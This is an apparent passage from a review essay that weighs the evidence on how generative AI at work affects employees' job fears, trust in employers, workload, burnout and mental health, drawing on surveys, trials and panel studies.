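Training people to use AI may not calm them. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed staff at an American state transport department before and after a pilot with generative AI. Concern about accuracy and privacy fell, but concern about jobs and skills rose. This fits Hartley and colleagues' learning-by-doing account. News about AI in the same months could also have caused this rise, so the comparison does not prove that the pilot did. Still, it suggests that employers shouldn't expect a course on using AI to settle questions about who will keep their job.

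### What union agreements can promise

A contract can limit what an employer does, unlike a reassuring conversation. De Leon and colleagues report that the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, has won AI protections in more than 30 newsroom contracts. It also won an arbitration ruling that the news company Politico must bargain before deploying AI tools. A reporter at the Daily News felt protected by her contract and trusted the union to speak to the company for her.

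Such agreements cover few people. Only 16% of American journalists at news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and about a third of journalists are freelance or self-employed. Several interviewees with a union contract did not know what it said about AI, so its terms could not reassure them.

In the team's small survey, 60% of workers wanted legal protection against AI-related layoffs, more than wanted retraining (53%) or clear communication (51%). Another question found that 45% said their employer already offered such protection. This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which non-union workers reported little or none, so some respondents may have been thinking of severance pay. About 40% thought their employer would not listen to concerns about AI, and 30% feared that raising them would make them look resistant to change. These findings don't show how a contract affects workers'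 fear. To learn that, researchers would have to survey the same staff before and after an agreement, along with similar staff who did not get one.

### Whether respected workers simply have safer jobs

Makridis's within-person comparisons rule out the explanation that some people are always cheerful, but not that something changes a worker's views of her employer and her job at the same time. For example, if a bank plans to close its payments department, managers may stop discussing careers with the staff there. The staff notice, give lower ratings for respect, and correctly expect to lose their jobs. A statistical model would link low respect to fear of job loss, even though more respectful treatment would not have saved their jobs.

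The risk of job loss differs between employers. Gallup found that among employees of organisations with at least 10,000 staff, 33% of those whose employer had adopted AI reported a shrinking workforce, compared with 23% of those whose employer had not. The adopters may have cut staff for reasons other than AI, but their employees had more cause for concern. However, Gallup reports that workers who rarely use AI appear more vulnerable to job loss. If so, frequent users' extra fear does not reflect greater danger, and a manager who reassures them may be correcting an overestimate of their risk.

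Good employers may also use AI differently. A manager who cares about her staff might buy tools that help them and turn down tools that would replace them. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* makes this plausible. It randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch a video about AI's benefits for productivity, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. Learning about displacement reduced managers' intention to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The experiment measured what managers intended, not what they later did or how their staff felt. If caring managers do hold back on replacing staff, their workers feel safer because of those decisions, and another firm could not get the same result by copying the way they talk.

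Fear can also affect how workers rate their employers. A worker who starts to think he will lose his job to AI may conclude that his employer does not care about him, even if nobody treats him any differently. Makridis acknowledges such problems in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, calling his strategy "not a claim of causal identification". He also looks at people who changed employers, inferring a move when someone's reported years in the job suddenly dropped. Applying that method to fear would show whether the same person feels safer in a different workplace, but not whether the reason is kinder treatment or a safer job.

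Reassurance may even be false. Selenko and colleagues recommend that employers tell staff a story about the change, such as "we are on the advanced side of technology", to reduce fear and help people form a new identity. Such a story could help the surgeon but harm the loan consultant if it persuaded him to put off looking for other work. Harvard Business Review's *When Creating an AI Strategy, Don't Overlook Employee Perception* (2026) calls instead for credible commitments to developing employees and redesigning their work. A commitment is credible if the employer would face consequences for breaking it, as it would for breaking a union contract.

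Employers probably affect how threatened workers feel, through what they do with AI at least as much as what they say. But the evidence doesn't show that management matters more than technology. In Makridis's models, frequent AI use is associated with about 3 to 12.9 points more fear and feeling cared for with 6 to 6.8 points less, so neither association is clearly larger.

### A trial of manager communication

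A trial could separate the effect of explaining the changes from the effect of actual job security. An employer about to introduce AI could randomly assign teams to one of three groups. In the first, managers would discuss an unrelated work topic with their teams for a fixed time. In the second, they would spend the same time explaining which tasks AI will take over, what will happen to the people who do them and what nobody knows yet. In the third, they would give the same explanation and a written guarantee, for example that no one will lose their job to AI for a year. The employer would have to assign whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues talk to one another.

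Outside researchers should run the surveys and keep individual answers from the employer, since staff who have just heard a reassuring talk may feel obliged to sound reassured. Before the conversation, soon afterwards and six months later, they would ask each worker how likely she thinks she is to lose her job and how much this worries her. They would also ask about pay, status and interesting tasks, because the guarantee would not address losses like the loan consultant's. Software logs could show how much people used AI, and recordings could show whether managers said what they were supposed to.

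The trial would need about 350 frequent users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 19% in the share who are afraid. It would need about 500 in each group if each team has ten frequent users and teammates' answers are somewhat alike.

The researchers would also need the employer's staffing plans at the start, and payroll records of dismissals and unfilled posts for a year or two afterwards. Good communication should reduce fear among people whose jobs are safe, but it may rightly increase fear among those whose jobs are at risk. Researchers who measured only average fear would therefore rate a comforting lie above an honest warning. They would also need to track retraining and job applications, because a worker who feels calmer and stops preparing could end up worse off than one who stayed worried.

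## Whether AI and the fear of it harm health and performance

A worker may lose sleep because she expects AI to take her job, or because AI has made the job more tiring. Researchers and journalists often merge these two causes of strain, although they call for different remedies. The translator in the earlier examples might lie awake because she thinks the agency will drop her. Or she might be sure of her contract but worn out from checking twice as many drafts a day as she used to write. A written guarantee of work would help only with the worry, and a lower daily quota only with the exhaustion.

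Fear of AI and changes to the work itself can each do harm without the other, so a survey that finds more burnout among AI users can't show why they are burned out unless it also measures both.

### The same workers when they fear for their jobs and when they don't

The best estimates for fear come from Gallup surveys that questioned the same American employees repeatedly. Makridis compared each worker's answers when she thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate her job within five years with her answers when she did not. He gives most of the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely workers' scores are spread. The right-hand column shows what these differences mean for a worker who would otherwise be in the middle of a line of 100, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

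| Outcome | When she fears for her job | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.20 standard deviations lower | She falls about eight places |
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher | She rises about seven places |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower | She falls seven or eight places |
| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely | One extra job-seeker for every 24 fearful workers |

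These differences are too small to make a contented employee ill, but they might matter to someone already close to exhaustion. About 19% of workers had this fear in early 2026, so even if the fear caused the whole difference in burnout, it would raise the workforce average by only about 0.03 standard deviations (0.19 × 0.18). The extra job-seeking may not be harmful, since looking elsewhere is a sensible way to cope with a threat.

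The differences Makridis found point the same way as those in decades of research on job insecurity but look smaller, although Gallup's article calls them comparable. In a 2002 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, the psychologists Magnus Sverke, Johnny Hellgren and Katharina Näswall found that job insecurity had a correlation of about −0.4 with job satisfaction and about −0.24 with mental health. A correlation of −0.4 implies that the most insecure fifth of workers are about 0.7 standard deviations less satisfied than everyone else, more than three times the difference Makridis found. For mental health, the implied gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, a little over twice his figure for burnout.

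Most of the older studies compared different people, so differences in temperament, which Makridis's method removes, may have inflated their correlations. The meta-analysis also adjusted its correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires. But Makridis's figures may be too low because they depend on a single question. Someone who answers "somewhat likely" one year and "not too likely" the next may hardly have changed her mind, and such cases weaken the measured association. The question also covers only job loss to technology, which is one part of job insecurity.

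As with workers' ratings of their employers, within-person estimates do not show what caused what. Exhaustion may lead to fear of AI, since a worker struggling to keep up has reason to think a machine could do better. Gallup's article has a heading about what fear "costs" the organisation, but in the text Gallup writes more cautiously that fear and falling engagement go together.

### Fear and what workers keep to themselves

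Fear could also harm performance by making people less willing to help one another. One example is knowledge hiding, which means deliberately concealing something a colleague has asked for, such as by pretending not to know, changing the subject or making an excuse. Suppose the payroll clerk from the earlier example is the only person who knows how to correct the December bonus run. If she thinks AI could do the rest of her job, she may prefer that nobody else learns how to do it.

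The Chinese survey that linked closer work with AI to job insecurity, which Li and colleagues ran in three waves, also found that less secure employees hid more knowledge. Kim and Kim's three-wave study of 402 Korean employees, which Liu and colleagues summarise, found that workers whom AI had made insecure felt less psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up or admit a mistake without punishment. Those who felt less safe hid more knowledge. The effect was weaker among workers who were confident they could learn AI.

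To estimate how strong such a chain is, researchers multiply its links:

indirect effect = (link from AI to insecurity) × (link from insecurity to hiding)

As a hypothetical example, if each of two links were 0.3 standard deviations, the indirect effect would be 0.09. A third link of the same size would reduce it to about 0.03. A chain can therefore be statistically significant and still make little difference to how often a colleague gets an honest answer.

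Surveying workers in several waves keeps one day's bad mood from affecting all their answers. But unless researchers also measure hiding at the start, they can't tell whether insecure workers began to hide more or had always hidden more. Workers also rated themselves on behaviour that few people like to admit. None of these results shows that a team did worse work.

In a Shanghai survey, Liu and colleagues found that AI use was more strongly linked to both sharing and hiding knowledge when workers sensed a competitive atmosphere. A firm that ranks its staff against each other may therefore get more of both. The evidence supports the claim that workers who feel threatened share less than they otherwise would, but not that AI makes workers secretive overall, since AI use in that survey had a much stronger link with sharing than with hiding. Wang and Long found that insecurity also discouraged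 new ideas.

### Eight months at a technology company

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, give the most detailed account of how AI changes the work itself. They studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. Ye regularly watched people work, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

Ye described three changes, which employees often made without being asked, in an interview with Counts, a writer at the university's business school. Employees took on tasks that someone else used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They worked during lunch and in the evening, because sending a prompt takes only a moment. They kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they sat in meetings.

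Some of the time AI saved one employee became work for another. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of the researchers' article, describes engineers who had to correct and finish code their colleagues produced with AI. Employees also absorbed work that might once have justified hiring someone. That would fit the payroll data in which young people's employment fell through reduced hiring rather than dismissals, though evidence from one company can't show that absorbed work is the reason.

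People at the company talked about momentum and being able to do more when they described using AI, but some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they described their work as a whole. Researchers could therefore find enthusiasm if they asked these staff about the tool, and strain if they asked the same people about their working week.

Ye and Ranganathan had no similar company without AI for comparison, and a growing technology firm may get busier even without AI. Their work shows how AI could add to workload without any manager demanding it. It is weaker evidence that the extra work made people ill, and Ye presents illness as a risk over time.

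Larger data sets also suggest that AI makes work busier. The review *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (2026) cites an analysis of 164,000 workers at 1,111 employers in which AI was increasing the speed, density and complexity of work. It also cites a study of 1,488 American workers who used AI, 14% of whom reported symptoms such as headaches, brain fog and slower decisions. Headaches are common among people who look at screens all day, so the 14% would be more informative if compared with a figure for similar workers who don't use AI.

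### Checking code that looks right

For *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 121 software professionals in 26 countries open questions about difficulties with AI. More than three-quarters used AI at work every day. The researchers grouped answers to a question about hard or stressful experiences by theme, and one person could appear under several themes.

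| Theme | People (of 121) |
|---|---|
| AI makes software harder to understand, control and maintain | 63 |
| AI creates extra work and raises demands | 59 |
| Learning the tools and working within their limits is a strain | 29 |
| AI changes expectations, responsibilities and relations at work | 10 |
| No difficult experience | 13 |

One developer said that reviewing AI code with subtle errors "took longer than writing the feature from scratch". Another said that bosses now expected faster work and assigned more of it. Developers also remained responsible for code they had not written and did not fully understand. This combination is known to cause strain, because high demands do more harm when workers have little control over how to meet them.

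The numbers can't show how common such strain is. Participants were asked to describe an experience, "if any", in which AI had made the job "more difficult, frustrating, overwhelming, or stressful", but they weren't asked about times when AI had helped. Some described such times anyway, including one who said AI had made the work much easier. Also, 102 of the 121 came from a platform that pays people to take part in research.

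The two routes are mixed in the questionnaire given to software professionals, which builds on a standard list of five sources of technostress: overload, intrusion into private life, complexity, insecurity and constant change. Fear of losing one's job therefore counts towards the same technostress score as having too much to do. In response to a separate question about careers, 55 people described doubts about whether software careers would stay viable, while 29 saw AI as an opportunity or no threat. A developer could be among both the 59 with extra work and those 29.

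Loss of skill is harder to measure, because people can perform better with a tool while becoming worse without it. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which radiologists with AI assistance found 13.8% more breast cancers than those without it. In another study, students solved more maths problems with the AI model GPT-4, but later did worse without it than students who had never used it. Students are still learning the basics, so this result is more worrying for trainee accountants than for experienced ones, to whom it may not apply.

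### Notes that write themselves and apps that give orders

How AI affects burnout depends a good deal on what the AI does. Burnout is usually described as exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a sense of achieving little. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, 20 of which measured it. Burnout was generally lower where AI tools took over paperwork and higher where AI systems monitored or directed workers.

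The most convincing evidence of a benefit comes from AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In one trial, researchers gave scribes to 66 practitioners at randomly assigned times, so they could compare those who had one with those still writing their own notes. The scribe reduced a combined score for exhaustion and detachment by 0.44 points, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 0.62. Few hospital staff in the interview studies feared for their jobs, so this trial comes close to isolating the effect of changes in the work itself.

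Fang and colleagues count two more randomised trials among the strongest evidence, but neither adds much on this point. One compared two scribes with each other. Burnout fell with both, but the trial had no group without a scribe, so it is unclear how much burnout would have fallen anyway. The other used AI to tailor a support programme for 120 nurses, so it tested AI as a treatment for burnout rather than as a change in the nurses' work. Some before-and-after studies of scribes found large improvements, including one at several American centres where the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 52% to 39%. Another before-and-after study found a fall from 42% to 35%, which could have been due to chance.

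Evidence on monitoring comes from surveys rather than trials. Among 953 Chinese delivery riders, those whose app controlled their work more closely were more burned out. A survey of 27,252 European workers linked AI monitoring and task allocation to time pressure, overload and less autonomy. Riders with the tightest schedules may already have had the worst jobs, but the proposed mechanism is straightforward, since riders can't slow down when an app sets their pace.

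Fang and colleagues' remaining group of studies covers how workers perceive AI, including whether they see it as a threat, and the results vary. One of the better-known early studies of AI and burnout, Kim and Lee (2024), is in this group. It followed 416 Korean professionals over three waves and found no significant direct link between AI adoption and burnout. Adoption was associated with more job stress, which was associated with more burnout, but this indirect link was weaker among people who were confident in their ability to use AI. That confidence is a coping resource in Lazarus and Folkman's sense. It is unclear whether it protects people as well against AI agents that do whole tasks, because being good at using such an agent does not make a worker harder to replace.

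The two routes can also combine. In a survey of 303 Chinese employees in the same review, those more aware of AI tended to feel less secure in their jobs. Greater insecurity was associated with more interference of work in family life, which was in turn associated with exhaustion. An anxious worker may stay late to prove her worth, and then both the worry and the longer hours tire her.

### Users who report less stress

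Some large surveys contradict the idea that AI wears people out. Hayes and Northup's *AI powers into the workplace* reports that in ADP's 2025 global survey, 11% of daily AI users were overloaded, compared with 23% of people who never used AI. Daily users were also more likely to be fully engaged in their work (30% against 14%).

These gaps are large, but the people being compared do very different jobs. A hotel cleaner, for example, has few uses for a chatbot and does tiring work. Hayes and Northup mention no adjustment for occupation, pay or country. They also found that frequent users were more confident of keeping their jobs, so part of the difference in stress could come from job security rather than AI. Healthy, energetic people may also be the first to try new tools, in which case AI users would seem healthier even if AI did nothing for them.

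Although the results of ADP's survey were mostly positive about AI use, daily users were four times as likely as non-users to say they were less productive than they could be. Hayes and Northup suggest that people may get more done with AI but feel that they have done less of it themselves.

In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026) adjusted for many of these differences. They used a US Census Bureau survey of 6,238 employed adults from March 2026, which asked about AI use for eleven kinds of task. Among AI users, 42% had household incomes of at least $150,000, compared with 17% of non-users. People who used AI for more tasks were slightly more satisfied with their lives, and adjusting for income, education, occupation and remote work barely changed this. They were also more often lonely, perhaps because they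 asked a chatbot things they would once have asked a colleague. Moderate to severe distress was about equally common among users (7.7%) and non-users (7.3%).

The adjustment makes it less likely that money explains the higher satisfaction. It does not account for people's earlier health, because the survey did not record how they felt before they started using AI.

Two studies from Finland seem to disagree. *AI and Worker Well-being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) used nationally representative data from 2018 to 2023 and found no systematic link between how intensively people used AI and their job satisfaction. Those personally involved with AI were more engaged in their work. *AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026) matched AI users with non-users who had been equally likely to adopt it, judging by their other characteristics. Users were 4.4 percentage points more likely to report stress,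 an increase of about a quarter on a baseline of roughly 17%.

Both results can be true, because the job demands-resources model allows work to become more absorbing and more draining at once. Employees at Ye's technology company described much the same thing. The matched comparison also found that AI users were more stressed than similar non-users, which suggests that ADP's figures may depend a lot on who uses AI. But matching accounts only for characteristics the survey recorded, so the Finnish result could still arise because ambitious employees adopt AI and also take on too many projects.

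*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026) studied more than 8,000 employees across 27 European countries. Those more exposed to AI, including automated tracking and task allocation, had slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction. The data did not support the researchers' hypothesis that this happened because exposure made people feel threatened, since AI exposure barely predicted who felt threatened.

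### Twenty years of German workers

Panel studies follow the same people for years, so they can show whether exposed workers' health changed as AI spread. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) used German data from 2000 to 2020 and found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health among workers in more exposed occupations. Physical health improved slightly, possibly because the jobs became less physically demanding. Before AI became widely available, wellbeing and health had moved in parallel in more and less exposed occupations, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

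An earlier version of the same study, presented in 2023 by the German labour research institute IZA, found that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their jobs and lives, though their mental health had not suffered. The two versions agree on mental health but not on satisfaction, so the mental health finding deserves more confidence.

The German data end two years before ChatGPT appeared. They also measure exposure by occupation, which can hide harm to the people who use AI. If one in ten workers in an exposed occupation used it, and it raised their strain by 0.2 standard deviations, the occupation's average would rise by only 0.02. HRD's *AI's impact on employee wellbeing, according to science* adds that the results may not apply to younger workers, the group whose hiring has since suffered most in exposed occupations.

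Older evidence from Chinese industry is more favourable still. *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined a panel survey of families with data on how far each city had adopted industrial AI. Workers' mental health was better where adoption had gone further, partly because of changes in work intensity and wages. This is weak evidence about office work in 2026, because a machine that lifts heavy parts reduces physical strain, whereas a chatbot that drafts reports gives workers more text to check.

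### Whether burned-out workers turn to AI

A worker who is too tired to write another report may let AI write it. Surveys would then find more burnout among AI users even if AI had exhausted nobody. Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, tested both directions by questioning 313 Chinese employees who already used AI twice, a month apart. In simplified form, their model has two equations:

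burnout in month 2 = a × burnout in month 1 + b × AI use in month 1 + c × enjoyment of the work in month 1

AI use in month 2 = d × AI use in month 1 + e × burnout in month 1 + f × enjoyment of the work in month 1

Because the model includes each outcome's earlier level, *b* measures whether heavy AI users became more burned out than their earlier burnout would predict. It was 0.11, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rise in step. The reverse link, *e*, from burnout to later AI use, was 0.14, but it fell to 0.07 and could have been due to chance when the researchers analysed the data another way. The link from AI use to burnout held in both analyses, but it was tiny, with AI use explaining only about 1% more of the variation in later burnout.

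The average link is small, but its strength varies across the parts of burnout. AI use was clearly linked to a later sense of achieving little (0.30) and more weakly to cynicism (0.12), while its link to exhaustion (0.08) could be due to chance. People who used AI heavily also came to enjoy their work a little less. ADP similarly found that daily users are less stressed but feel less productive. In both cases, AI seems to weaken people's feeling that they did the work themselves, which may bother them even when the work is easier.

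Two rounds of questions can't separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person, and a month is a short time for burnout to develop. A deadline could also increase both AI use and burnout, with neither causing the other.

Another weakness of nearly all these studies is that the same person reports on both AI and her own state of mind. Someone in a bad mood may exaggerate both how much AI has changed her job and how tired she is. Fang and colleagues list a survey of 300 Pakistani employees in which exposure to AI correlated with stress at 0.72, which is so high that the two sets of questions may have partly measured the same thing. Employers' software logs and sick-leave records would be a useful check, because neither depends on how the worker feels when she fills in a form.

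The evidence that AI harms workers is strongest where it directs or monitors them, and weakest for the general claim that using it causes burnout. A tool that removes hated paperwork can reduce strain, at least in medicine. Fear of losing one's job is associated with somewhat worse wellbeing, even when researchers compare the same workers at different times, but the difference is smaller than headlines about an anxious workforce might suggest.

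### A diagnosis for fear of replacement

Stephanie McNamara and Joseph Thornton, at the University of Florida, have proposed the term "AI replacement dysfunction" for the distress of people who have lost their work to AI or expect to. Their description includes anxiety, insomnia, depression and a loss of identity. It is not a recognised diagnosis and does not appear in the DSM or the ICD, the main diagnostic manuals doctors use.

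McNamara and Thornton argue from existing research on automation, job insecurity and unemployment, not from a study of patients showing that these symptoms occur together. That research gives good reason to expect distress, since losing a job often harms mental health, but it does not show that losing a job to AI causes a different condition from losing one to a factory closure. Doctors can already diagnose an adjustment disorder when someone reacts unusually badly to an identifiable event, such as redundancy.

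To justify a separate diagnosis, researchers would need to find patients whose symptoms, recovery or response to treatment differed from those of other people who had lost their jobs or feared losing them. Clinicians who saw the same patient would also have to agree on whether that patient had the condition. The surveys of employees offer little sign of a widespread disorder. Burnout rose modestly in Gallup's panel, and distress was nearly equal among AI users and non-users in the Census survey. But these surveys leave out unemployed people, who would probably be the worst affected.

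The word "dysfunction" is a problem too, because a bank clerk who correctly expects her department to close, sleeps badly and starts applying for other jobs is responding reasonably to bad news. The label might remind doctors to ask about AI when a patient can't sleep, but they can ask about her work and treat the insomnia without a new diagnosis.
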